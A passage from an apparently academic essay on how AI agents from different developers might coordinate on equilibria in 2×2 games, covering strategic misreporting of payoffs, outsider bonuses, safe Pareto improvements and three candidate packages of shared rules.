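If the rule uses payoffs that developers report, a developer may gain by misreporting them. The calculations in this part are elementary and apply to 2×2 games with two strict equilibria. In the version of G(0) with x = 4.1, player 1 gets 4 at (a, a) and 2 at (b, b), but both rules select (b, b). Suppose player 1 falsely reports that (b, b) is worth 0.2 to her. The product of the losses at (b, b) falls to 0.2 × 4.1 = 0.82, below the 1 at (a, a), so both rules now select (a, a).

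This lie works by making it appear that player 1 would lose almost nothing by leaving the equilibrium she dislikes. Player 2 has the opposite incentive, so both may exaggerate. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a similar problem with beliefs. Before a game of chicken, each player may claim to expect the equilibrium they prefer, whatever they really think, to push the other into giving way.

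A false report that only adds a shift has no effect under risk dominance. Under the rule that puts payoff dominance first, it can change which equilibrium is selected, but the player who makes it can't gain. Suppose player 1 prefers (a, a) and pretends to prefer (b, b). If player 2 prefers (a, a), an honest report would lead to (a, a), while the lie leads to whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant. If player 2 prefers (b, b), an honest report would lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, while the lie leads to (b, b), which player 1 likes less.

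A more harmful lie makes an outcome look like an equilibrium when it isn't one. Suppose player 1 gets 5 instead of 3 in G(0) when she alone plays b. She then does better with b whatever player 2 does, and in the only equilibrium both players get 2. If she reports 3 instead of 5, the reported game is G(0), and the rule that puts payoff dominance first tells both to play a. Player 2 plays a and gets 0, while player 1 plays b and gets 5. Under risk dominance she needs a bigger lie. She has to report a payoff below 0, so that her apparent loss from leaving (a, a) exceeds 4 and the product of the two players' losses there exceeds the 4 at (b, b).

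An outsider can also exploit payoff dominance with real payments, which work like the earlier fines on player 1. Suppose the outsider wants both players to choose b in G(0) and promises player 1 a bonus of 2.1 whenever player 2 chooses b. Player 1 then gets 4.1 at (b, b) and 4 at (a, a), so the rule that puts payoff dominance first switches to (b, b). Player 2's payoff falls from 4 to 2, although the bonus lowers no payoff in the table.

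### What commitments can replace

If agents can verify each other's payoffs, false reports no longer work. In games like G(1.5), even an unverified promise to play a is believable. In some cases, binding commitments also let agents improve the outcome without agreeing on an equilibrium.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers players who each send a representative to play a game for them. The players can jointly instruct their representatives to use only some strategies or to pursue payoffs that differ from the players' own. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a set of instructions that leaves every player no worse off than by default, however the representatives would have played.

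Comparing two games without solving either requires an assumption about how play in one relates to play in the other. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) assume that removing strictly dominated strategies does not change how people play, and that isomorphic games are played in corresponding ways. The second assumption amounts to isomorphism invariance, so it does not cover opponent-dependent shifts. In their example, one version of chicken has the same structure as another, with every payoff v replaced by 2v + 4. Both players do better in every outcome of the new game than in the corresponding outcome of the old one, so both should prefer the new game whichever equilibrium they expect.

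Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how players can create such a game themselves. In their version of chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, but conceding is strictly dominated, so nobody expects it. Before playing, the players exchange symbolic moves, "dare" or "swerve", and commit to real actions and payments that depend on those moves. If player 1 says "dare" and player 2 says "swerve", player 1 really dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays player 2 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1.

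With similar commitments for the other cases, every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Two players who both say "dare" get −2 each instead of −9, and two who both say "swerve" get 4 each instead of 3. The symbolic game has the same structure as the original without the option to concede, so players who accept isomorphism invariance have no reason to play it differently. Whatever they choose, neither does worse than before.

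The method can't help in the battle of the sexes. The pure equilibria give the players 3 and 1 or 1 and 3, and they can't raise their total above 4 even by paying each other. Making either equilibrium better for one player would therefore make it worse for the other, so a safe improvement has to leave the payoffs 3 and 1 unchanged for both. A change of the form mv + k that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all payoffs unchanged, so the players can't improve the 0 they get from a mismatch either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that safe improvements exist in almost every game that isn't constant-sum if an outside party is willing to take on some of the risk by trading payments that depend on the symbolic outcome.

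Best-reply invariance would make more changes safe. If agents share a rule that satisfies it, any bonus that depends only on the partner's action is a safe improvement, because it keeps the solution and doesn't lower any payoff. Under a rule that puts payoff dominance first, such a bonus may not be a safe improvement, as with the bonus in 2.1. But developers on either side of the dispute can accept Oesterheld and Conitzer's more modest assumption.

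Other commitments need simpler mechanisms. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises whose violation the other players can detect by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players submit computer programs that can renegotiate. If the programs would otherwise reach an inefficient outcome, they move to one that is better for both players.

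A simple version, in which the two programs replace any mismatch with (a, a), would remove the difficulty in G(0). A player who chooses a then gets 4 whatever the other does, while a player who chooses b gets 4 if the other chooses a and 2 if the other chooses b. Choosing a is never worse and sometimes better, so neither player has to trust the other to choose it. But each must be sure that the other's program will carry out the replacement, because a player who chooses a still gets 0 if a mismatch isn't replaced.

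### Three packages

The table lists three combinations of requirements that agents could share. These suggestions follow from the representation principle, and no developer has adopted them as standards. All three include isomorphism invariance, restricted to renamings that can actually arise, and an agreed way of merging duplicated actions.

| Package | Further requirements | Suitable conditions | Main weakness |
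|---|---|---|---|
| Public payoffs | Payoff dominance first, then risk dominance | Both agents read the same verified payoffs | Outsiders can change the solution with bonuses, and small disagreements about payoffs can cause a mismatch |
| Incentives only | Best-reply invariance, with risk dominance in 2×2 games | Agents know only how much better one action is than another | Both players may end up at a much worse equilibrium |
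| Commitments | Removal of strictly dominated actions, then safe improvements | Agents can make binding or checkable commitments | Some games have no safe improvement, and the agents may still fail to match |

The first two are consistent in 2×2 games with two strict equilibria, since the rules in question satisfy them there. The third does not determine which equilibrium is selected, so agents can combine it with either of the others. An agent with the public-payoffs package could also rely on incentives alone when it lacks verified payoffs, but both agents would have to know that it lacked them. If only one believed that the payoffs were public, one would play a in G(0) and the other b.

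Developers who have no common rule for choosing equilibria may have no common rule for choosing packages either. In G(0), a developer who adopts public payoffs has an agent that plays a, and one who adopts incentives only has an agent that plays b, so the choice between the two packages is itself G(0). Adding encounters in which both packages lead to the same action doesn't change this, because each developer's payoffs are then a positive multiple of those in G(0) plus a constant. A developer who applies payoff dominance to this choice will pick the package based on payoff dominance, and likewise for risk dominance, so neither rule can settle the question for someone who doesn't already accept it.

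In G(0) the developers agree about which outcome they would like, but in bargaining problems there are several efficient outcomes and the parties prefer different ones. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) argue that learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation can fail in these problems because each side may cooperate according to a different standard for a good outcome. They illustrate the failure in experiments.

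The earlier game with payoffs of 10 and 1 at (a, a), 2 and 4 at (b, b), and nothing otherwise shows how this could affect the choice of a package. A developer whose agents usually take the first role would favour the product of the gains, which selects (a, a). A developer whose agents usually take the second role might favour the equilibrium whose worse-off player gets more, which is (b, b), and might propose a common unit of payoff to make the comparison possible. Both standards are reasonable and both developers want to cooperate, but if each builds in its own standard, their agents get nothing. Safe improvements do not remove this disagreement, because agents that commit to a better version of the game still have to play it.

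Once one package is in wide use, a newcomer does best to adopt it too, because a mismatch is worse than joining either convention. The two packages are not equally likely to become widely used. For encounters like G(0), a developer who is unsure which package others will choose should adopt public payoffs only if more than two-thirds of its agents' future partners are likely to use that package.
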